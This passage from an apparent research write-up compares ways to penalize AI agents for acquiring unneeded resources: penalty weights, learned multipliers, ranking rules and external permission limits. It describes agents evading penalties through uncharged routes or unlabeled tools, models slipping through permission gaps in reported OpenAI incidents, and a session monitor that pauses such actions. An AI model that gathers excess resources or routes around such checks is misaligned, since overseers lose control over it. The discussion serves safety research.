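These models were all trained with unknown rewards, so their behavior can't show what a fixed charge does as capability grows. Lamb and colleagues trained two model sizes with the same ten formulas, but the rollouts ended at different lengths and the budgets were meant to fit a model's normal use. A direct test would train several sizes of one model with the same charge, vary the reward for success separately, and give each agent some tasks that need the resource and some that don't. If the argument is right, unneeded requests will rise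 with size and reward. A rise only in needed requests would count against it.

### Four ways to respond

| Response | If task rewards grow | If the agent gains more from a resource | If the agent finds an uncharged route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale the weight | Restores the balance | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| Learn the multiplier | Adjusts during training | Adjusts during training | Misses it |
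| Rank restraint above success | Still works | Still works | Misses it |
| Enforce a limit from outside | Still works | Still works | Works only if the limit covers the route |

The simplest response to a larger task reward is to scale the penalty weight by the same factor, so a developer who doubles the reward for success also doubles the weight. Keeping the reward between 0 and 1 avoids the need to rescale. Both methods preserve the original exchange rate between task reward and resource cost, but that rate may no longer be suitable if the new agent can do far more with a server than the old one could.

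A learned multiplier rises until the agent meets its limit, so unless it is capped, it can compensate for larger rewards and for better use of the resource. But it doesn't stop the agent from acquiring more than the task needs. If the limit is an average of 10 calls and a new model needs only 4, the multiplier can fall to zero, and the model can make 6 more calls without penalty. The developer would have to tighten the limit as agents improve. The multiplier also stops adjusting when training ends. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) addresses this by adapting AUP's weight online, with a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. A guarantee about a rate suits frequent small harms better than a single disastrous one, and the method depends on someone recognizing the undesirable outcomes.

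Ranking rules remain the most effective as rewards grow. Under the four-level reward of Yang and colleagues, premature escalation earns −1 even if the developer raises the reward for a restrained success from 1 to 10. But the rule also forbids escalation that would have been worthwhile, and that loss increases with the value of the task. The rule applies only to tools labeled as risky, so a capable agent can avoid the penalty by reaching the same result through an unlabeled tool.

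External limits don't depend on what the agent has learned, which is why Li and colleagues recommend enforcing permissions outside the model. These limits can still fail, as they did in OpenAI's incidents, when its model found gaps that earlier models had not. OpenAI then added a monitor that reviews each session as a whole and can pause it, because steps that look acceptable one at a time can add up to something the user would refuse. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. The first version of the monitor was deliberately conservative, and OpenAI has since been tuning it to interrupt users less often. The trade-off is much like the one in choosing a penalty weight, since a more sensitive monitor stops more harmful actions but also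 more useful work.
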